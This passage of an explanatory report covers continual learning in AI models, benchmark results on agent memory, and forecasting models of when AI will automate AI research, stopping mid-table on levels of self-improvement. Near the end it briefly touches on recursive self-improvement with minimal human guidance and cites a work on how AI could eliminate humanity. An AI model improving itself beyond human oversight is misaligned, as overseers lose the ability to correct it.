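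Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates. In an ordinary transformer, the attention layers respond to every new token, but the weights never change after training. The Google model, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at intervals between these extremes. One block might change every few dozen tokens and another every few million. The fast block picks up details and soon overwrites them, while the slow one changes only in response to recurring patterns. Hope did better than standard transformers of the same size at predicting text and finding facts in long documents, but the largest version had about 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

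Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has worked on another difficulty: a network that trains for long enough can lose its plasticity, or ability to learn new things. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler linear model achieves. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input or had become duplicates of one another.

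Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

u ← η·u + (1 − η)·|h|·Σ|w|

The unit's output is h, and Σ|w| is the total strength of its outgoing connections. With η close to 1, the score u changes slowly, so a unit isn't replaced just because its output was briefly small. After each training step, the algorithm replaces a tiny fraction of the units, the lowest-scoring ones, with new random units. At a fraction of 0.0001, a layer with 1,000 eligible units has one replaced every ten steps. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output at first, and the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning through the whole series.

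According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, and has founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. The 2024 experiments don't establish that forgetting is curable, because they used small networks and tested whether a network could keep learning new tasks, not whether it remembered old ones.

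The most conventional approach is for the developer to retrain the model often. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. The developer can mix in old data to prevent forgetting, and test each update before releasing it to every user. But the developer has to work out from a session what the model did well, which is easy if the user kept its code and hard if the user stopped replying. A shared update also can't teach the model one person's preferences, such as a particular editor's dislike of crowded charts.

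### Whether AGI needs it

Some definitions of AGI require continual learning. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The paper treats very long context windows as hiding this gap rather than closing it.

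The total score is hard to interpret because every ability has equal weight. A model that remembers nothing from one day to the next would still score 90 if it had full marks for every other ability. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part. But their definition only makes continual learning part of AGI, so forecasters can't use it to determine whether AI without continual learning could do most jobs, or do AI research.

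The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a model couldn't do most jobs without continual learning. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the lack of it a huge bottleneck. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and their improvements didn't last. After he had rewritten four of a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one were often good, but by the following session it had lost what it had learned about his preferences.

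Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next pupil written notes about what went wrong. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

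In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon. He accepted that it is cheaper to teach a common skill, such as using a browser, once than to have every copy learn it separately, but said that most of what people do at work differs between companies and even between days. For example, a biologist he met had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for that, but a laboratory makes hundreds of such small judgements and can't build a training pipeline for each.

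Sutton's objection, as he told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, is that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen next. In his view, an intelligent agent learns throughout its life by acting, seeing the consequences, and adjusting itself to get more reward. Patel suggested that imitation might be a good starting point for this kind of learning. Sutton answered that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and lose out to others whose methods scale better.

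Sutton's complaint describes the models of 2022 better than those of 2026. An agent that trains by running programs and reading the error messages learns from the consequences of its actions. But its weights stop changing when training ends, so the complaint still applies to everything the agent experiences after release.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's first essay, thought the difference between people and models was one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that a lack of learning was usually what held agents back. In mid-2025 they couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn much about a job.

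One of the writers of AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, answered the same essay differently. He agreed with Patel about most dates but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be doing much of the research needed to develop it. Until then, he argued, developers could retrain their models every week and later every day. Patel found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. The reply under his second essay was that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If the solution was 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, a fivefold speed-up would bring it within one to three years.

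That reply assumes that AI can do most of a researcher's work without first learning on the job, but Patel's main claim is that it can't. Better benchmarks can narrow this disagreement by measuring how much agents already learn from their work and how much their limited learning hurts their performance.

### What the tests have found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of problems with a hidden regularity that no model could know from its training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned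 becomes false. Other sequences involve poker, a shared codebase, sales forecasts, radio signals and outbreaks of disease.

A strong model might do well on these without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each agent a second time with its history wiped before every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.2 out of 1 without its history and 0.4 with it, it has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.8, or 25%. The best systems gained about that much.

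| Form of memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises when the window fills | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
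| Notes that the model keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Full history in the context window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats purpose-built memory systems. The margins of error, mostly between three and nine points, make that less certain for the top-scoring systems, and with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system tied with the full history. The results show more clearly that expensive memory systems didn't produce more learning, and that the larger Claude model learned no more than the smaller one.

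Results also varied widely between tasks. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain on sales forecasts and 44% on the database. On the disease studies, agents learned almost nothing, apparently because they relied on coincidental patterns. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The longest sequence had only 90 problems, and the researchers tested no method that changes a model's weights.

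A low gain can also mean that the problems had little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by building some task sequences in which part of an earlier solution is useful later. For example, a program written for the third task can do half of the ninth. It compared these with ordinary sequences, which did not guarantee such reuse, in coding, online research and language reasoning. Differences between good and bad memory designs were much clearer on the controlled sequences than on the ordinary ones, where they hardly showed. On the ordinary sequences and on unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse, presumably because it gave them irrelevant experience.

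Other results are more favourable to written memory. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with several kinds of memory over 30 simulated workdays. For every model, the software scored higher with each kind of memory than without any. But the score fell in 11 of 50 cases when the researchers added a separate memory system to the one built into the software.

The most recent large test is the *Continual Learning Exam* of October 2026. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in one job. In one task, the agent reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a fault in it, repairs it, shows that the repaired version is secure, and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier results at each step. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each passed 33.2%.

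Those figures measure reliability at least as much as learning. To pass an assignment, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, and a failure ends the ladder. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of ladders and finished 23% of them. Among the ladders that reached each later step, it passed the second assignment in 66%, the third in 69%, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%. So there is no sign that it lost track of the work as the ladders went on, although the ladders that lasted longest were probably also those that suited it best. Measuring how much the retained experience contributed would require wiping the agent's memory between tasks and comparing the scores, as Asawa and colleagues did.

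The software around the model made a large difference. Six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with a program called Hermes-Agent and 17% with another called OpenClaw. Some of a model's apparent inability to learn may therefore come from faults in how its software stores and presents experience, which developers can fix without new theory.

### The predictions for 2026

Staff at Anthropic were publicly optimistic about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Amodei has also suggested that models may learn enough from a long context window to make a separate breakthrough unnecessary. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He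 said this in an interview on the podcast No Priors, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind still listed continual learning as missing in 2026.

Douglas's prediction is hard to score because he didn't say what would count as "satisfying". On a generous reading, an agent that keeps useful notes for months would qualify, and the SCLATE results suggest that such notes help. Patel's standard would require an AI video editor to know its employer's tastes after six months as well as a person would. No published test result comes close to that, and the best gain on Continual Learning Bench was a quarter of what was possible.

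The published scores are also out of date. Continual Learning Bench tested nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the October exam left out GPT-6 Astra, which was already available. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after both tests. They may do considerably better, but Opus 4.7 did poorly against a smaller model, which is a reason not to assume that general progress brings better learning.

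Patel's own forecast has held up better so far. In December 2025 he predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. He expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years. The prediction for 2026 resembles what happened, since agents got better memories and developers retrained some models more often. The prediction about human-level learning can't be tested for years.

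### Shared experience and the speed of takeoff

Unlike people, copies of a model could pool their experience. If 10,000 copies each work for a day and every copy then learns from all of them, each gains 10,000 days of experience, or about 40 working years. Patel calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which one AI in effect learns every job at once, without having to write better versions of itself.

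Pooling experience across copies could also make up for slow learning. In the reply to Patel's second essay, the writer from AI 2027 imagined AI that needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person. Together, 10,000 copies would still learn ten times as fast as one person, so a skill that takes a person six months would take them about 18 days. He excepted skills that can't be practised in parallel, such as winning a war, because an AI can't fight a thousand wars to collect data.

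AI might improve very sharply if it could learn as efficiently as a person. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as much from each experience as the best people, with the same amount of computation, would far surpass them almost immediately. Greenblatt concludes that AI companies will probably automate their own research before they reach such efficiency, or that efficient learning will need much more computing power than a brain uses. In the first case, human-like continual learning would result from the last stage of the roadmap instead of leading to it.

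Patel himself expects no sudden jump, because the first versions will be poor and competitors will soon copy them. He also expects diminishing returns from additional copies. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pooled experience halves an AI consultant's error rate. Going from one copy to a thousand would cut the rate from 40% to 5%, but going from a thousand to a million would cut it only to about 0.6%, because most of what the extra copies encounter is already familiar. A company with a million customers would then have a smaller advantage over one with a thousand than you would expect from their customer counts.

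The time it takes to find out whether something worked also limits learning, and running more copies doesn't shorten it. If a research project takes three months to succeed or fail, 10,000 copies can learn from 10,000 projects at once, but they can apply what they learned to a new round of projects only four times a year. In programming, where a test may take seconds, they could go through thousands of rounds a day. Pooled experience could therefore produce sudden gains in programming and other work with fast feedback, but much more gradual gains in the judgement needed to choose research projects.

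## Forecasting models that date the stages, April 2025 to late 2026

In AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, AI first masters coding, then acquires what forecasters call "research taste" (skill at choosing research projects), and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote the story. The scenario was based on two technical forecasts, one for when AI would master coding and one for how quickly the later stages would follow. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced both forecasts with a single model and revised its dates several times.

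### The speed-ups in AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher would do the same for a researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments.

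For each milestone, the forecasters estimated how much AI would speed up software research and how long people would take to reach the next milestone with no help from AI and no extra chips.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5-fold | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25-fold | 19 years |
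| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000-fold | |

If people alone would need H years for a step, and the speed-up rises by equal proportions from a to b along the way, the step takes

H·(1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years

The first step takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04)/1.61, or about 0.4 years. The next two take about 3.6 months and 1.9 months. In total, the three steps complete 118 years of human research in roughly ten months, close to the one-year median that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulations.

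The last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, is the least certain. The forecast's 80% range for how long humans would need without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If humans would need 10,000 years rather than 95, the step would take about 17 years with AI rather than two months.

The fivefold speed-up at the start is also a judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. If coding took up half of a research project, making it 100 times as fast would not quite double the project's pace. To reach a fivefold speed-up, a company would have to reorganise its work, for instance by giving its chips to the best projects instead of sharing them among teams that take turns coding and running experiments.

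Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a 2,500-fold speed-up into parts to show what the highest figures would require. An AI could reach 2,500 by choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power, though any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

### Extending the time horizon

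The date of the superhuman coder came from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. They started from 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025 and assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

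They gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They argued that people who can do a one-month task need little extra skill to do a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. This calculation shows that the assumption has a large effect. It leaves out help from AI and the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap.

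| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

On the superexponential curve, infinitely many doublings take a total of 45 months (4.5/0.1), so every horizon arrives by December 2028. Raising the required horizon from ten years of work to 1,200 years adds four months. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of curve more than on evidence about what coders need.

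The blogger titotal made this curve a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that largely praises the critique, calls the curve's weirdness unjustified. The reply's author had earlier set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes but didn't think the criticisms overturned their conclusions.

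The forecast's second method depended less on that curve. It estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and then added time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland allowed three months for learning to handle large codebases and six for working without ready-made tests. This gave him a median of 2028.

However, the program overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. If AI speeds up research 1.1-fold now and 8.5-fold at that milestone, the forecasters' intended formula gives a 1.87-fold speedup halfway there, but the code gave 3.06-fold. This error made the superhuman coder's predicted arrival about nine months earlier. The forecasters disclosed the bug in December 2025, after Lifland had already moved his time-horizon result from 2027 to 2029 in response to other feedback.

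The title of AI 2027 also suggests more confidence in the year than its authors had. In April 2025, Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. One forecaster explained in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027* that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each of the scenario's authors who worked on the forecast. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing.

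### The AI Futures Model in three stages

In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate forecasts with one model that runs from the present to superintelligence. Its inputs include the leading company's computing power and staff, METR's time horizons, and estimates of AI's coding ability and research taste. Some of these come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

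In outline, the model repeats four calculations:

effective compute = training compute × S

experiments = [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

research output R = experiments × research taste

(dS/dt)/S = R·S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the combined coding labour of people and AI. The weight w sets the relative importance of K and L. The last line is a version of the feedback equation from the economics of research, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and research taste, which raises research output and therefore S.

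The number ρ measures how well labour can substitute for computing power. The forecasters' median is about −0.15, which makes each slightly dependent on the other. If the two are weighted equally, 100 times the coding labour yields 6.8 times as many experiments, and 10,000 times the labour yields only 23 times as many. Automating coding therefore helps a great deal at first and then less and less, because the supply of chips limits the number of experiments.

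Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder. The model estimates the time horizon such an AI would need and the corresponding effective compute. This improves on extending a line through METR's results because it allows for slower growth in chips and staff and for increasing help from AI. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105%, a modelling device that lets the curve cross 100% at a definite level of capability instead of approaching it forever.

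Stage 2 runs from the Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. It goes quickly if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, if taste improves quickly with effective compute, and if a shortage of chips doesn't waste the new coding labour.

In stage 3, AI does all the research. The model's next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median one. AI 2027 measured these leads in doublings. If the best human gets four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, a lead of two doublings, then the superintelligent researcher leads the best human by four doublings and gets 16 times as much value. A superintelligent AI meets a similar standard on virtually all cognitive tasks.

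A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI's research speed-up to take less time than the one before. The forecasters estimate whether better research taste alone could cause this, without more chips or coding labour, and call the result a "taste-only singularity". Such a singularity depends on taste improving faster than good experiments become harder to find.

In the median case, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last in the older model and 1.2 times as long in the new one. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. The forecasters are far from sure which is right, and doublings speed up in 38% of their simulations. The full model also adds chips over time, so its takeoffs are faster than they would be with taste alone.

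Lifland and Kokotajlo ran the model with their own estimates and then adjusted the results. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, which he moved to 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. For the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, he gave a 30% chance of less than one year and a 60% chance of less than three. The model's figures were 26% and 43%, but it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

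Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029, although he intuitively felt that the milestone was less than five years away. He widened the range on both sides, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He also gave faster takeoffs somewhat more probability.

Kokotajlo was less sure about the link between start dates and takeoff speed. In the model, as in Davidson's, an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo thought the opposite might be true, because a later start would leave far more computing power available when the first capable system arrived.

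### Why coding automation moved back

The forecasters compared the old and new models using Lifland's median settings. The old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model predicted one in December 2031, three to five years later.

About two of the five years came from modeling AI as contributing less before coding is fully automated. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled the pace of research would also permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate falls back over time, and AI's contribution rises more slowly.

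The remaining three years of the delay came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower expected growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. Most of the delay therefore came from better modeling, and disappointing progress explained only part of one year.

### METR's simpler model

The new model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, found it sensitive to assumptions that were hard to check and wrote a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, leaves out time horizons and research taste. Its two main equations are

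dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E))

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, L is human labour and C is computing power. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't do, so at f = 0.99 each remaining task gets 100 times as many people. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1.

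Kwa's 2032 date follows roughly from his assumptions. He assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these growth rates increase effective compute 13-fold a year. With the middle values of his ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% of the tasks requires about two million times as much effective compute, which would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. His full simulation has a median in 2032 because he expects growth in computing power to slow after 2029.

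The same calculation gives early 2029 at the fast end of the range for v and mid 2034 at the slow end. This spread is still much narrower than the one Kwa found when he varied one assumption in the larger model.

Automation adds little to research output in this model. At the model's middle values, α is about 0.21, so having 100 times as many people on every remaining task raises output only 2.6-fold (100^0.21). Output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most runs, mainly because computing power keeps growing. Kwa concludes that existing trends could produce very powerful AI in the 2030s without complete automation or superhuman research taste.

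He can't test the model against past data, since AI did little AI research before 2025. His result is useful mainly because several of his assumptions are conservative. He assumes that AI never automates everything, that capability never grows superexponentially, and that people can't compensate for the tasks that lag behind. Both models also omit AI's wider effects on the economy.

### From 2028 to 2049

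Kwa varied one assumption in the larger model, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Suppose that in January 2026 the 80% time horizon is half an hour and the next doubling will take 5.5 months. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, it is 13.6 doublings away. With a growth factor g, the wait is

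5.5·(1 − g^13.6) / (1 − g) months

and at g = 1 it is 5.5 × 13.6.

| Growth factor g | Fourth doubling takes | Total wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 months | 26 months | early 2028 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 months | 42 months | mid 2029 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 months | 75 months | early 2032 |
| 1.1 | 7.3 months | 145 months | early 2038 |
| 1.2 | 9.5 months | 298 months | late 2050 |

This calculation ignores changes in computing power and help from AI, yet its range is close to the one Kwa found. Kokotajlo tried a smaller change in the full model. When he replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential one, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, the date became 2030.

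Measurements can't yet determine the factor. After three doublings, the runs at 0.8 and 1.2 would be less than seven months apart. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was 3.6 doublings wide. Longer tasks would help, but they cost more to build, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have nearly given up measuring time horizons by 2027. Kwa proposed relying instead on uplift, the ratio of what people produce with AI to what they produce without it.

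### What happened to the roadmap's stages

Neither model has a separate stage for reasoning. A new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, appears only as a rise in software efficiency or a change in a trend. The AI Futures Model represents agency through time horizons and coding, and self-improvement as feedback that runs through all three of its stages. METR's model includes only a rising share of automated research.

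Neither model has a variable for continual learning. Kokotajlo named continual learning and learning from less data as the two limits on current AI that seemed especially plausible to him. He wouldn't have been surprised if progress so far was only a small part of the way to human level, but he thought human-level continual learning might be a few years off.

He doubted that AI needed on-the-job learning to automate research. Developers could instead retrain models often, pool the experience of their copies, give agents large collections of files, and quickly build training environments for missing skills. Patel, by contrast, expects automated researchers to need on-the-job learning first.

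AI 2027 had partly allowed for Patel's view. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would require new science, perhaps a way to learn from less data. They guessed that people would need about five years to find it, or one year with research running five times as fast. If Patel is right, the speed-up would be smaller and the five-year estimate too low, so a forecast that correctly dated the superhuman coder could still be many years off on the superhuman researcher.

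### Uplift and revenue

In the first revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's new results. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. A comparison of events with AI 2027 also pointed to 2028, since progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

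By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need and that people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to set the effective compute for the milestone.

For their simplest uplift forecast, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as productive, that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

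| Current coding uplift | Doublings to 20-fold uplift | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2-fold | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4-fold | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The first row uses the top of a range from a METR study. METR thought the range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The last row uses the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who may have overestimated. Although these starting points are very different, they move the date by less than two years, compared with more than twenty for the growth factor. Increasing the doubling time from five months to ten moves the middle row's date to early 2030.

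The revenue method extrapolates the relationship between a leading company's revenue and the capability of its models. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on a general capability index, or about a year's progress, but the forecasters expected slower growth. They still had to guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder, and a company's revenue also depends on how many chips it devotes to serving customers.

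All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He took this as some reason for confidence, but he had chosen the inputs to all of them. The group also acknowledged that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

The August model also accounted for the time needed to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The overall dates became only slightly earlier.

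### The November revision

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the group to conclude that AI was speeding up research far more than its model had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that historical rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

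Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, roughly 2^0.8. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. In August, his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had been about the end of 2028. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

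| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the automated share of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |

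The earliest date deserves the least weight because it comes from the small fraction of runs that matched the new estimate, and those runs combine unusually aggressive assumptions. If the model failed because of its structure, selecting its most extreme runs won't fix it. The forecasters looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the dates moved later.

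Most of the other methods also rely on a single source, Anthropic, because they start from its recent pace or its staff's reports. Outsiders can check little of this information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Other observers also shortened their forecasts, though not always by as much. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

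Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration may come from extra computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive. He cites a model in which doubling this computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold. If the total acceleration is twofold, the doubling explains about 31% of it on a logarithmic scale and leaves a 1.6-fold acceleration unexplained. He suspects that extra computing power matters as much as AI, but for that to be true, computing power for experiments would have to have more than doubled relative to its trend.

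He also objects to the step after the superhuman researcher. METR's evidence is about AI research, where companies have plenty of data and can test ideas on their own chips. It doesn't show that AI superhuman at this work would soon match the best surgeons, lawyers and managers, whose skills may depend on data that nobody has collected. AI Futures Project had itself called its model's translation from research ability to general ability "very rough" in December 2025. The forecast of expert-level AI across all fields before 2028 depends on both that translation and METR's estimate.

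## How far AI has taken over AI research, 2026

The last stage of the roadmap combines automated research with a feedback loop in which each improvement helps produce the next, but the two don't have to arrive together. AI could run a whole laboratory without speeding up research. The feedback can also begin while people still do much of the work, if each new model makes the team building its successor more productive.

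*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that AI doing a larger share of AI research doesn't demonstrate a sustained cycle of improvement. The cycle also doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself, because it can run through an organisation of agents, people, automatic tests and chips. Genewein and colleagues likewise use "self" only to mean that AI contributes to AI development.

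OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". A few weeks later, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

### Five levels of self-improvement

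OpenAI's 2024 levels ranked the kinds of work AI can do. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which 35 Chinese researchers published in September 2026, instead ranks the decisions that people hand over to AI as it improves itself. The table follows the summary in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and adds an invented example of a model that is weak at statistics.

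| Level | What AI decides | Example |
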